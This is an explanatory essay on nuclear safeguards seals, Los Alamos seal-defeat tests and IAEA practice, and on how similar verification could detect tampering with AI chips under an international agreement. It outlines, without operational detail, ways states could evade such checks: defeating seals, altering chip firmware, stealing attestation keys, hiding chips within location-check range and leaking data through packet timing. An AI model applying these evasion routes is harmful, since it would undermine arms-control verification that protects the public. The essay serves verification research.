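Electronic seals depend on the secrecy of their keys. Under the IAEA's definitions, the agency cannot authenticate data from equipment, or draw conclusions from it, if a component critical to the equipment's security has been compromised. A stolen key would therefore make a seal's future records unusable. It would also cast doubt on older records, unless the agency could show that it had received them before the theft.

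The IAEA counts over 17,000 of the 27,900 seals verified in 2021 as passive. Most of the others were presumably electronic, and inspectors may have checked some of those more than once. These figures count checks over a year, not seals in place. The American Nuclear Society has published IAEA figures from an earlier year showing 24,800 seals in place on nuclear material and equipment, and 1,563 surveillance cameras. Some of the seals protect the cameras and other instruments, which are also left unattended in the state's buildings.

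### Why use two measures?

Once spent fuel is in a dry storage cask, measuring it again may mean opening the cask behind heavy shielding. If inspectors relied on one seal and it broke by accident, they could lose their knowledge of the contents and have no easy way to regain it. For material that is difficult to verify, the IAEA therefore normally combines two measures, such as a seal and a camera or two different types of seal, which it calls *dual containment and surveillance*. Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, it approved such a system for a dry store in Brazil.

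The second measure, if independent of the first, can guard against both accidental failure and deliberate evasion. Suppose that a store holds 1,000 casks and that each measure has a 1% chance a year of failing by accident. With one measure, inspectors would lose track of about ten casks a year. With two, both would fail on the same cask only about once in ten years. Similarly, if a state has a 20% chance of getting past each measure unnoticed, its chance of getting past both is 4%.

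However, the agency can't have both benefits in full. To avoid opening ten casks a year, inspectors have to accept a cask as undisturbed when one measure has failed and the other looks intact. A state that can get past one measure then only has to make the other appear to break down, so the 4% figure no longer applies. To keep that figure, inspectors would have to treat every failure as suspicious, which would mean opening casks again. A sensible compromise is to tolerate occasional failures and investigate when they become frequent or coincide with other oddities.

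All of this assumes that the two measures fail for different reasons. If one power cut disables both, or one corrupt technician has access to both, the second adds little. The IAEA reports that its digital cameras, electronic seals and unattended instruments were available more than 99.9% of the time, but it calculates that figure from equipment failures, so a seal that someone had bypassed without detection would still count as working.

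At some storage sites, the IAEA can now use a laser curtain instead of sealing every cask. The curtain detects anyone or anything that enters a defined area. By the end of 2024, the agency had installed such systems at five facilities in four states.

### The Los Alamos tests

The best-known independent tests of seals come from Roger Johnston's Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the US weapons laboratory. Johnston wrote in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2005) that the team had studied tamper detection for 13 years and worked for more than two dozen government agencies and companies. In these tests, to *defeat* a seal means to get past it without the inspector noticing at the next inspection, so cutting it off doesn't count.

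*Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia) examined 94 passive and electronic seals, many already in use for critical purposes, and found ways to defeat all of them. A fuller report from April 2002, *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco), added results for 198 more seals. A later summary, *Cargo Security Issues* (Security Laboratories, 2020), covers only 244 seals, so the two sets probably overlap. The team found at least one successful attack on each of the 244 seals, and 393 successful attacks in total.

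| Successful attacks on 244 seals | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the fastest attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

These times are for people who had practised, and learning to carry out an attack well often took much longer than devising it. Still, the median time to devise an attack was 12 minutes, which suggests that most of the weaknesses were obvious to experienced people who looked for them.

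Expensive seals were hardly better than cheap ones, although prices differed by a factor of up to 10,000. The correlation between a seal's price and the time needed to defeat it was 0.10, so price accounted for about 1% of the variation in that time. Each extra $100 added an average of 27 seconds. The team also defeated electronic seals, so adding electronics does not by itself make a seal secure.

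A state has the sealed container in its own building for a month or a year, so it makes little difference whether an attack on the seal takes 43 seconds or 43 minutes. That difference would matter far more to a thief who has to open a lorry at a motorway stop. Even an attack that took a thousand times the 43-second median would be finished in 12 hours. Attack times matter to a state mainly where the container is on camera or inspectors are in the building every day.

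### Do the results apply to IAEA seals?

The team classified about 19% of the 244 seals, or roughly 46, as having some role in nuclear safeguards. They weren't necessarily IAEA seals, because Americans also use "safeguards" for the measures that protect their own country's nuclear material. The tests also predate the FVPS and the agency's newest electronic seal. The results therefore don't give a failure rate for the seals now on the world's plutonium, but they do show that a seal can be widely used for important purposes and still have a weakness that specialists find within hours.

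The IAEA has its own procedure for finding such weaknesses. New equipment must first pass validation, which confirms that it works as designed. It must then be authorized for safeguards use, which includes a vulnerability assessment by the agency, outside experts or both. The detailed results must stay confidential because they would help anyone planning an attack, so outsiders cannot tell how the agency's seals would do in a test like Johnston's.

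The IAEA has called the metal seal "simple, robust and reliable" and describes seals as very efficient at deterring unauthorised access. The metal seal has been in use for over 50 years, but that record is weak evidence of deterrence, since a successful attack would by definition have gone unnoticed. Long use also gives opponents more time to study the design.

A better defence is that a state usually has to defeat several seals and can't afford a single mistake. In the store of 200 cans, it needs to open four. Suppose that inspectors check every seal and have a 30% chance of recognising each one that someone has opened. They would then detect the diversion with a probability of

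$$1 - 0.7^4 \approx 76\%.$$

If the state took small amounts from 40 cans, detection would be almost certain. But this calculation assumes that the state runs a separate risk of being caught at each seal. The Los Alamos team looked for methods that work against a whole type of seal, and a state that has found one can use it on all four cans, however many seals the inspectors check.

Inspectors guard against this by continuing to measure some of the cans. Checking the contents of 11 randomly chosen cans gives a 20% chance of picking an empty one, however good the state is at defeating seals. If the seals work as assumed above, checking both seals and contents gives an 81% chance of detection. If the state can defeat the seals without trace, that chance falls to 20%. An agency that isn't sure about its seals can therefore use them to measure less often, but it shouldn't stop measuring.

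### Procedures and secrets

If spending more on a seal adds so little security, it makes sense to look at how inspectors use it. A metal seal is useful only if the inspector records its marking, examines the container and the wire, and sends the seal to someone who compares it with the record. An inspector who glances at a row of 200 seals and ticks a box would miss a crude forgery of even the best design. Johnston's team continued this kind of work after he moved to Argonne National Laboratory, which described the team's task as demonstrating ways to defeat physical security and then developing countermeasures.

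The comparison also needs a reference record that the state can't change. For a metal seal, this is the record of its inner markings, and for the FVPS, the reference photographs. Both are safest at the IAEA's headquarters. If the state could replace the photographs, it could attach a new seal and supply pictures that match it. Checking seals in the field gives the IAEA an answer sooner than checking them in Vienna, but it carries a related risk because the inspector relies on a handheld device that travels through the country under inspection. The IAEA has to guard that device as carefully as the seals.

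Johnston's own remedy also depends on a secret. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Anti-Evidence Seals* (2006) presented four devices that use it. A conventional seal has to preserve evidence of an entry until the inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to remove it. An "anti-evidence" seal instead stores secret information whose presence indicates that no one has entered, and erases it as soon as it detects an entry. To hide the entry, the intruder has to recreate information that is no longer in the building but that the inspector still knows. This works only if the seal detects the entry and the state hasn't already read the secret out of it.

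Good procedures and well-kept secrets don't help if inspectors cannot return. North Korea openly removed the agency's seals in 2002. In Iran, the agency has reported a "loss of continuity of knowledge", according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*.

Even when inspectors have full access, there can be too many seals for them to handle. Sweden plans to bury its spent fuel, and casks will travel from an encapsulation plant to the repository roughly every day for several decades. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) concludes that sending inspectors to attach, verify and remove every seal would be onerous, and considers letting the state's operators do it. Because the operators are the party under inspection, the agency would need some other proof that they attached each seal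 to the right cask at the right time, such as camera footage or signed electronic records. The agency's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) also lists the ability to track casks securely in transit without an inspector present among its 17 most important needs for outside support.

A data centre would face the Swedish problem on a larger scale if inspectors sealed its server enclosures. With 100,000 chips and a 1% yearly failure rate, technicians would have to open an enclosure almost three times a day just to replace broken chips.

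## Detecting tampering with AI chips in working data centres

Technicians open servers to replace dead chips, memory, fans, power supplies and network cards, and to fix loose cables and leaking coolant pipes. A can of plutonium needs no such maintenance and can sit under seal for years. A server with eight H100s turns about 10 kilowatts of electricity into heat and soon shuts down if its cooling fails. Any enclosure around it needs openings for power cables, network fibres and air or coolant, and a state could use each of these openings to reach the chips.

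### Five thousand openings a year

If 5% of 100,000 chips need service each year, technicians would make 5,000 legitimate openings, or almost 14 a day. If the chips sit in racks of 72, as many of Nvidia's newer ones do, technicians would open each rack an average of 3.6 times a year.

The 5% is an assumption, but experience with large training runs suggests it isn't far too high. Meta reported in 2024 that training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, and it attributed 58.7% of those interruptions to the chips. That is about one chip-related interruption a year for every ten chips, although a restart fixes some faults without anyone opening the server.

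When technicians open an enclosure, inspectors lose continuity of knowledge for every chip inside it, including those that needed no repair. The table is based on the assumptions that inspectors check every seal once a month and that each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm.

| Chips per enclosure | Openings per enclosure a year | Chips exposed in an average month | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
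| 1 | 0.05 | 420 | 1,200 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 3,300 | 150 |
| 72 | 3.6 | 26,000 | 17 |

With one seal per rack, repairs would expose a quarter of all the chips every month, so the seals would do little to preserve what inspectors know about the chips. Sealing each chip separately would reduce the number exposed to 420 a month, but inspectors would have to explain 100 false alarms a month.

A large attack would still stand out among those alarms. If false alarms occur independently, their monthly number usually stays within about 20 of the average. If the state tampered with 1,000 chips and inspectors recognised half of the broken seals, they would get about 600 alarms instead of the usual 100. If it tampered with only 20 chips, the ten extra alarms would fall within the normal variation. A faulty batch of seals could also raise the number, so inspectors would need several months of records to tell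 what was normal.

The operator could reduce the chips' exposure to tampering by never opening a sealed server in its rack. Technicians would remove the whole server, install a sealed spare, and repair the original in one room under the inspectors' cameras. If each repair took a week, about 96 servers would be out of service at any time. At eight chips per server and $30,000 per chip, the operator would need spare chips worth about $23 million, less than 1% of the value of the whole stock. This seems a reasonable price for letting inspectors watch one room instead of 1,389 racks.

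### Tampering that breaks no seal

A seal protects plutonium well because a state has to physically reach the metal to use it. But the restrictions on a chip depend partly on software, which the state can change through the network cable that has to stay connected.

If engineers find a mistake in the firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip, they may be able to switch off the restrictions on every chip in the building in one night. They could also steal a chip's own key and forge its reports, or steal the manufacturer's signing key and write altered firmware that the chip accepts as genuine. Someone may also have put a flaw into the design before the chip left the factory. None of these methods requires anyone to open an enclosure in the data centre, so inspectors could examine all 100,000 seals and find nothing wrong.

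*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from July 2025 by Mauricio Baker of RAND and four co-authors, is the most detailed study of how to deal with this. They interviewed 18 experts and started from a framework that the IAEA uses. They limit the problem to large-scale computing, meaning thousands of chips running for several months, and divide it into four tasks:

- check that the state has described its declared computing work accurately;
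- check that the declared work follows the rules;
- check that declared data centres do no large undeclared work;
- check that the state has no large hidden data centres.

A state will choose the violation that is least likely to get it caught. Baker and colleagues conclude that the chance of detecting a violation is therefore roughly the inspectors' lowest chance of success across the four tasks. If inspectors have a 90% chance of success at three tasks and a 30% chance at the fourth, they should plan on a 30% chance of detection.

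The paper proposes six largely independent "layers" for carrying out these tasks. One uses security features in the chips, two use separate devices that record network traffic or physical signals such as power, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Each layer is meant to be able to verify compliance on its own. The paper treats cameras and site inspections as supplements because a state could clearly get around them if they were used alone.

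The table applies this distinction to the measures that could reveal tampering.

| Measure | What it can detect | How soon | What it misses | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Physical entry | Next inspection | Software changes, stolen keys, factory flaws | Seals in use; enclosures for AI servers proposed |
| Tamper response | Physical entry | Immediately inside the enclosure; outside, at the next missed report | The same | Used in small devices; proposed for AI servers |
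| Unique markings | Swapped chips or covers | Next inspection | Changes that leave the marking intact | In use on seals; proposed for chips |
| Cameras | People and equipment near the racks | Minutes to weeks | Software changes and work done out of view | In use |
| Signed reports from the chip | Altered software, missing records | Hours | Stolen keys, hardware flaws | Basic functions on sale; full system proposed |
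| Location checks | Chips moved far away | Hours | Short moves, copied keys | Known method; large system still to be built |
| Network taps | Traffic that doesn't match declared work | Hours to weeks | Results that leave by another route | Designs |
| Power and current sensors | Work that doesn't match the declaration | Seconds to a day | Small or well-disguised work | Laboratory prototypes |

Enclosures, markings and cameras do not detect software attacks, even when combined, so an inspectorate needs at least one measure that shows what the chips are doing.

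### Enclosures and tamper response

A tamper-evident enclosure for a server would work much like a sealed plutonium container. It would have to let coolant and cables through without leaving room for a probe, and inspectors would have to examine its walls as well as its seal. Baker and colleagues list designing and manufacturing tamper-proof server enclosures among the unsolved research problems.

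The flexHEG design described earlier would add a tamper response. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), if sensors in the enclosure detected an intrusion, it would erase all the secrets inside, including the key that signs reports. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The sensors would work independently of the other electronics, so that nobody could trigger this response remotely.

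Erasing the key prevents the chip from signing further reports, so the verifier would learn of the intrusion when the next report failed to arrive. But if the chip can run without the key, the state can still use its computing power. Blowing the fuses would stop the state from using the chip, but it would also destroy some chips by mistake, because sensors sometimes react to vibration or a failing battery. If false triggers destroyed 0.1% of chips each year (an invented rate), the owner of 100,000 chips would lose 100 of them, worth $3 million. A large operator could afford that, but a government would worry more about an enemy who learned how to set off the fuses everywhere at once.

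Repairs complicate any tamper response because the sensors cannot distinguish a technician opening the enclosure from an intruder. The designers could provide an authorised way to open it, but a state would then try to obtain the authorisation. Alternatively, the enclosure could erase its key at every repair, and inspectors could install a new one afterwards. With 5,000 repairs a year, they would have to do this about 14 times a day.

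Smaller devices that respond to tampering already exist. Banks, for example, keep cryptographic keys in *hardware security modules*, which can erase the keys when someone breaks in. But one expert told Baker and colleagues that security researchers had broken the guarantees of every such module they had got hold of. A state would also have more time than most researchers. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, points out that a state could practise in secret on copies of the equipment until its attack worked reliably.

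### Markings and cameras

A unique marking helps inspectors notice that a state has replaced a chip with another of the same model. The marking might be a random pattern in the surface of the chip's package, photographed before delivery like the reference pictures for the IAEA's newest seal. The chip can also carry an electronic equivalent called a *physically unclonable function*, a circuit whose outputs depend on tiny, accidental manufacturing differences. Either should be much harder to copy than a serial number.

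Inspectors can read an electronic marking remotely, but only by relying on a chip they may not trust. To read a surface pattern, they need to see the chip, which normally sits under a metal cooler. If removing and refitting the cooler takes an hour, the 230 checks calculated earlier would take 230 working hours and interrupt the operator's work on each server. Reading patterns on the outside of sealed enclosures would be quicker, but inspectors would miss a chip that the state had swapped during a repair.

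Cameras are better suited to frequent repairs because they record each one. Inspectors could compare the recordings of 14 openings a day with the operator's repair log and look for visits missing from it. They could also see whether a technician left with more equipment than he brought. However, a camera cannot show what a technician typed on a laptop or detect someone altering the firmware from another building.

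Cameras are also the easiest of these measures to introduce. The IAEA has decades of experience with them, and data centres already use security cameras. The low-tech option for tracking chips in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) includes cameras and visits to count the chips and examine them for tampering. Both require physical access, and therefore a closer agreement between the governments. A comparison of treaties by Uppsala University (2026) found that inspectors from international institutions use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other directly. A chip agreement with its own inspectorate could therefore draw on more experience with permanent cameras than one in which the United States and China inspected each other.

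### Reports signed by the chip

A chip can help to detect altered software through *attestation*, in which it uses a secret key to prove its identity and the software it is running. A typical check works as follows:

1. When the chip starts, a small program in permanent memory checks the firmware's signature and refuses to load firmware without a valid one. This is called secure boot.
2. The chip computes a hash of the firmware, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the firmware.
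3. The verifier sends a random number.
4. The chip signs the hash and the random number with its key. The random number prevents the state from replaying an old answer.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved firmware.

A successful check only verifies the chip at that moment, and the state could load other firmware immediately afterwards. Baker and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer could remove the option to disable secure boot, or the chip could have an irreversible counter that advances whenever unapproved firmware runs. They also suggest checking at random times and using an electricity meter to show whether the chip has restarted.

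They also want to use these features for *workload certificates*, in which the chip signs a record of the code, data and model behind each result. A state would presumably hand over the certificates for permitted work and delete the rest. To expose deletions, each chip could keep a running count of the certificates it has signed. If the count is 412 and the state hands over 411 certificates, one is missing. The verifier could also add up the chip-hours on all the certificates and compare the total with how long the chips ran.

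A state could get around this by building a cluster that mixes governed chips with unrestricted ones. The unrestricted chips would exchange data with the governed chips and keep no record of it, and a full set of certificates wouldn't reveal this. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that every chip require proof from its neighbours that they follow the same rules.

Parts of this system are already on sale. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, and its newer Blackwell chips support *confidential computing*, which protects data while the chip is processing it and can prove which program the chip ran. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted such features to run confidential safety tests on AI models. These projects show that the basic functions work between parties that mostly cooperate, but making them work against the government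 that owns the data centre is much harder.

Researchers have publicly demonstrated physical attacks on chip attestation. Baker and colleagues also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in related technologies from Intel and its competitor AMD. A high count can partly reflect a thorough search, but these systems still had many flaws when customers started using them. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with a firmware update, but not those in the hardware, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues therefore expect reports from today's chips to remain open to attack unless manufacturers make a major effort.

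The verifier may also distrust the manufacturer, particularly one headquartered in the inspected state. Baker and colleagues would transfer the authority to approve firmware from the manufacturer to the verifier. To look for deliberate flaws, specialists would take apart a random sample of chips layer by layer and compare their circuits with the published design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so they might work on many copies at once and examine a different layer of each. The inspection would destroy the chips and require manufacturers to disclose designs they consider trade secrets.

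### Location checks

IAPS says manufacturers could add the location check described at the start to existing chips with a firmware update, but someone would also have to set up the trusted servers in or near the main data-centre hubs. It lists this among the methods that could be ready in about a year. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* had concluded in 2024 that location checks based on signal timing are harder to deceive than GPS but much less precise.

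The timing is precise enough to show that a chip has left the continent, but not that it has moved across town. Moving a chip 100 km farther away adds only one millisecond to the round trip, and signing the answer also takes time. If a chip next door to the server takes one millisecond to sign, the verifier can conclude only that it is within 100 km. The verifier cannot subtract that millisecond, because a state that has extracted the chip's key might sign faster on another machine. Placing a trusted server inside the declared building removes most of the network delay but not this uncertainty. A state could therefore hide chips on its own territory by keeping them close enough to pass the check.

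In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published *Tracking AI Chips*, a detailed assessment of these checks as a way to enforce export controls. It compares methods by whether regulators can verify the result, how accurate and secure the method is, and how easily they can repeat the check. It recommends signal-delay checks run from a central system, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It considers signal-delay checks more robust than inspections by video or of chips that owners send by post, the method that CNAS proposed in 2023. They also cost less than visits by inspectors and can keep up more easily as the number of chips grows.

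CSET is cautious about how much this would achieve. It expects the checks to be affordable, though not trivially cheap, and to help mainly by giving investigators leads and raising smugglers' costs. It also warns that location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. The results are only leads because chips can fail to answer for innocent reasons. If the system checks 100,000 chips every day and 0.1% fail to answer because of repairs or network faults (an invented rate), it will produce 100 false alarms a day. Inspectors could investigate only the chips that fail to answer for a week, but it would then take a week to detect a theft.

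CSET's advice on organisation would also apply to an international agreement. It wants one body to know where each chip is supposed to be and to report when it is somewhere else, even after the chip has changed hands several times. A certified third party would run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Regulators would first let companies choose and test their own methods, then decide whether to require a particular one. That is sensible for export controls, but an agreement between rivals would need a common method from the start, because neither government would accept a test the other had designed for itself.

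Legislation has moved faster than the technology. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, according to IAPS. The bill does not specify a method and requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law.

### Network taps

A network tap copies the data that passes through a cable. Training on thousands of chips requires constant communication between them, so a verifier who can see the traffic can compare it with what the declared work should produce. This comparison doesn't depend on the accuracy of the chips' own reports.

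The quantity of data is the main obstacle. Baker and colleagues put the data rate at terabytes per second between individual chips and around 100 gigabytes per second between servers. At those rates, the data from one tap would fill a one-terabyte disk in 0.1 to 10 seconds. The fastest links are also proprietary and built closely into the hardware, so manufacturers would have to redesign parts of it before anyone could tap them. Taps between servers are easier to install but capture less of the chips' work.

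*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes moving the tap to the edge of the data centre. Passive splitters in the optical fibres copy all the data that enters or leaves. The verifier receives and stores only hashes of this data, and the state keeps the data itself. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks for the corresponding data, which goes into a secure facility for checking. If the state substitutes harmless data, its hash won't match the stored one.

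As with chips, if 1% of records come from forbidden work, 230 random audits have a 90% chance of including at least one of those records. A computer can do these audits, so 230 a day might be feasible even though 230 physical inspections would not be. The audits could still miss some violations, because a state would try to disguise forbidden work.

A state could also hide a message in the timing of its data packets, which hashes of their content wouldn't show. Cankaya and colleagues specify a gateway device that removes such signals. The device is still a design, and they estimate that developing a demonstration model would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Even a perfect gateway would not stop someone from carrying a trained model out of the building on a few disks, so guards would have to search people as they leave.

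The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* combines taps with physical security. It assumes that the state and all its companies work together to deceive the verifier. Cameras, sensors or guards would continuously watch the perimeter, the taps' cables, and everyone who enters or touches a device. Inspectors would examine seals and a sample of the monitoring equipment from time to time. Neither side would trust a chip made outside its own country, even after an inspection. In the draft, seals are a useful extra layer of protection against tampering but never the only one.

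The draft also sets a budget for the monitoring equipment of less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, that means less than $300 million, or ideally less than $30 million. The draft aims to use parts that are already available, so that countries could install the system within weeks or months of an agreement. This timeline seems optimistic, because two rival governments would have to examine and accept the equipment before anyone switched it on.

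### Power and current sensors

Sensors that measure power or current are more developed, because researchers have tested them on real chips. They are meant to detect computing work that doesn't match the operator's declaration, whether the state made it possible by changing the firmware, stealing a key or exploiting a factory flaw.

Two studies from late 2026 used an Nvidia H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, in equipment supplied by the engineering company Amodo Design. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tries to identify what the chip is doing from its power signal. Its 1,610 five-second recordings cover 17 openly available AI models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. Of these recordings, 930 are genuine and 680 are ones in which the operator tried to deceive the sensor. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026)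 tests a situation closer to a real inspection, in which the operator declares that the chip only serves a finished model to users but hides periods of training among that work.

Testing deliberate deception is an advance over measuring only honest operators, but the data are a small basis for an inspection system. All 1,610 recordings last about two and a quarter hours in total, and 100,000 chips produce that much data in less than a tenth of a second. Even if a method made no mistakes on the 930 genuine recordings, its true false alarm rate could be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, testing each of 100,000 chips once a day would produce 300 false alarms a day.

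Inspectors would also need to install the sensors. Baker and colleagues estimate that tight margins of error could require a sensor for every chip, which would mean making millions of devices for the world's data centres. One sensor per rack would be far cheaper but would allow more hidden work. The sensors would need protection against tampering, and inspectors would have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

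Most of the other technical measures are at an earlier stage, partly because the field is young. Baker and colleagues found in early 2025 that most of the open problems were receiving little or no work. In 2024, donors gave $4.1 million for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, enough to buy about 137 H100s. Interest has grown since then. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May at which more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders can gather trustworthy evidence about AI systems without full access to them.

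### People who would have to know

The measures that rely on people need much less new technology. Baker and colleagues point out that a state needs accomplices to tamper with chips, hide the work from sensors and run the forbidden project. OpenAI's published list of GPT-4 contributors has 287 names, and Google's list for Gemini has 1,254. Both lists probably leave out some of the people who maintain the data centres.

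Inviting employees to report violations openly would achieve little in a country that monitors its citizens' phones and computers. The paper proposes that relevant employees regularly visit an office that the verifier secures, and that they all stay for the same length of time so that anyone with something to report doesn't stand out. Employees could also compare the state's declarations with what they know from their work, which might reveal a false declaration even if they were unaware of any violation.

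Whistleblowers are more likely to expose tampering when more people know about it. If 100 technicians know and each has an independent 1% chance of revealing it in a year, the chance that at least one does so is 63%. For a team of ten, it is less than 10%. The chances are probably not independent, since a government would pick loyal people and threaten them all in the same way. A physical attack on thousands of chips needs many people, but a small team can change firmware over the network. Whistleblowers are therefore least likely to reveal firmware changes, which seals also miss.

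### Which IAEA tools carry over?

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. She asks how technically complex each counterpart would be, whether it would need cooperation between countries, who would be willing to introduce it, and how soon they could. Her main discussion covers three of the tools.

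| IAEA tool | Counterpart for AI | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | Public database of news, research, company announcements and shipments of computing hardware | High |
| Voluntary reporting by states | Developers publish extra information, such as whether they take part in outside audits | Medium |
| List of all nuclear material at a facility | Confidential list of all hardware in a data centre | Low |

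The IAEA's database collects new items twice a day and tags them by country, facility and stage of the nuclear fuel cycle. Analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or correcting the entries. Krawec argues that independent researchers could build a public version for AI without permission from any government or company. Such a database could help find suspicious purchases, but it would rarely reveal an altered chip.

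Krawec gives her lowest rating to the hardware list, the tool that matters most for detecting tampering. Inspectors need a list of what should be in the building before they can check seals, markings or signed reports, and with 14 repairs a day the operator would have to update it constantly. She considers the list unrealistic in the short term because no international body exists that could demand it, not because listing chips is difficult. Her ratings are therefore most useful to people who want to know what they could start without a treaty. Negotiators who already had a treaty would probably put the hardware list first.

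Krawec also recommends copying the IAEA's practice of comparing information from sources such as declarations, inspections and open sources. For chips, inspectors could compare a repair log with camera recordings and signed reports. To hide one altered server, the state would have to make all three agree.

### Inspection and secrecy

Governments and companies will resist most of these measures because data centres hold valuable secrets. A developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model whose weights fit on a few disks. Intelligence services and armed forces also use data centres for work whose subject is itself secret.

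A person standing next to a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Inspectors who count servers, check seals and watch repairs therefore put the model weights at little risk, provided that escorts stay with them and they bring only equipment that the state has examined. For the same reason, these inspectors learn essentially nothing about whether the chips are being used for forbidden work.

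Measures that reveal the chips' work could be used for spying. Baker and colleagues propose analysing the sensitive data on a small *trusted cluster* that both sides protect. The verifier supplies and runs the computers, so it can trust the result. The state controls the room around them, blocks radio signals, searches people as they leave and limits how much information comes out, perhaps to a single "pass" or "fail".

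Limiting the output protects model weights well because they are so large. The weights of DeepSeek's R1 take up about 700 gigabytes. A hidden transmitter would need more than 20 years to send them at one kilobyte a second, and eight days at one megabyte a second. But even one kilobyte a second adds up to 86 megabytes a day, or about 15 million words of text, and leaking a single page that names a target could harm a military user.

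Objections about secrecy are therefore easier to manage when they come from companies than when they come from armed forces. A government might still let inspectors count the chips at a military site without seeing how it uses them. Baker and colleagues note that declaring which chips a state owns is less sensitive than declaring their use, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept their nuclear weapons. Inspectors could then tell whether chips had left the site, but not whether the state was running forbidden work there. If 10% of a stock of 100,000 chips were exempt from checks on their use, the state could complete a training run of $10^{25}$ operations on them in 29 days without moving a chip or breaking a seal.

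## Undeclared sites and lost access

The sample-size formula uses $N$, the number of cans or chips in a group, which inspectors take from the state's own declaration. If the state leaves a building off the declaration, inspectors can reach a 90% verification level for everything on the list and still have no chance of finding what is in that building. The formula therefore assumes that the declaration is complete, and it also assumes that inspectors can get in. One or both assumptions failed in Iraq, North Korea and Iran.

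### Iraq before 1991

Iraq accepted comprehensive safeguards in 1972. In the 1980s, inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year to check the reactor fuel. They always found it there, including a few tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Meanwhile, several thousand people worked on a secret enrichment programme, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors didn't enter and partly at sites the IAEA didn't know about. The programme mainly used huge electromagnets to enrich uranium. Few outsiders were looking for this method, which the United States had dropped after the Second World War because it was so inefficient.

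Iraq designed its plant at Tarmiya to make about 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. When bombing stopped the work in January 1991, the programme had produced only about 1.3 kg of enriched uranium, roughly half at an average of 7% and the rest at 3%. This was less than a thousandth of a significant quantity. A goal stated in kilograms would therefore have missed the danger even if it had covered these sites, because the danger came from the plants and the people who knew how to run them.

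The ceasefire terms of April 1991 allowed the IAEA to search anywhere in Iraq. That June, inspectors photographed lorries carrying the magnets away from a military base near Fallujah while guards fired over their heads. Iraq admitted to the programme in July.

After invading Kuwait, Iraq also planned to extract the uranium from its declared fuel, but it cancelled the plan when bombing destroyed other equipment it needed, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* by Mauricio Baker, then at Stanford University. Baker found no case in which a state under a comprehensive agreement had actually tried to divert a significant quantity from a declared facility. Inspections may have deterred governments, or governments may have found it easier to work at undeclared sites.

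### North Korea's 90 grams

In May 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all of it in 1990, from damaged fuel rods. That is about 1% of a significant quantity. Inspectors tested the claim by working out the plutonium's age.

Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 every 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the clock starts again at zero. After $t$ years, the ratio between the two is about

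$$\frac{\text{americium-241}}{\text{plutonium-241}} \approx 2^{t/14.3} - 1,$$

or 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. If North Korea had separated everything in 1990, all samples from mid-1992 should have shown a ratio of about 10%. Instead, the samples had several ages, which pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The analysis proved the declaration false but did not show whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing. To find out, the IAEA asked in February 1993 to inspect two sites that looked like hidden waste stores in American satellite images. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT, though it suspended its withdrawal that June. In 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor without letting inspectors record where in the reactor each had been. This destroyed the best remaining evidence of how much plutonium the reactor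 had produced.

A deal with the United States later that year put the rods into storage under IAEA seals. They contained an estimated 25–30 kg of plutonium, or three to four significant quantities. The deal collapsed in 2002, and in December North Korea removed the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. The IAEA knew almost at once, well within its three-month goal for spent fuel. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

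### What the IAEA changed after Iraq

The IAEA already had the right to request a *special inspection* at an undeclared site, and it requested one in North Korea. But Baker notes that governments generally consider one appropriate only when there is credible evidence of a violation. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been a reactor, but the agency did not carry out a special inspection.

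An early reform, called modified Code 3.1, requires states to submit the design of a new nuclear facility as soon as they decide to build it. Previously, they could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

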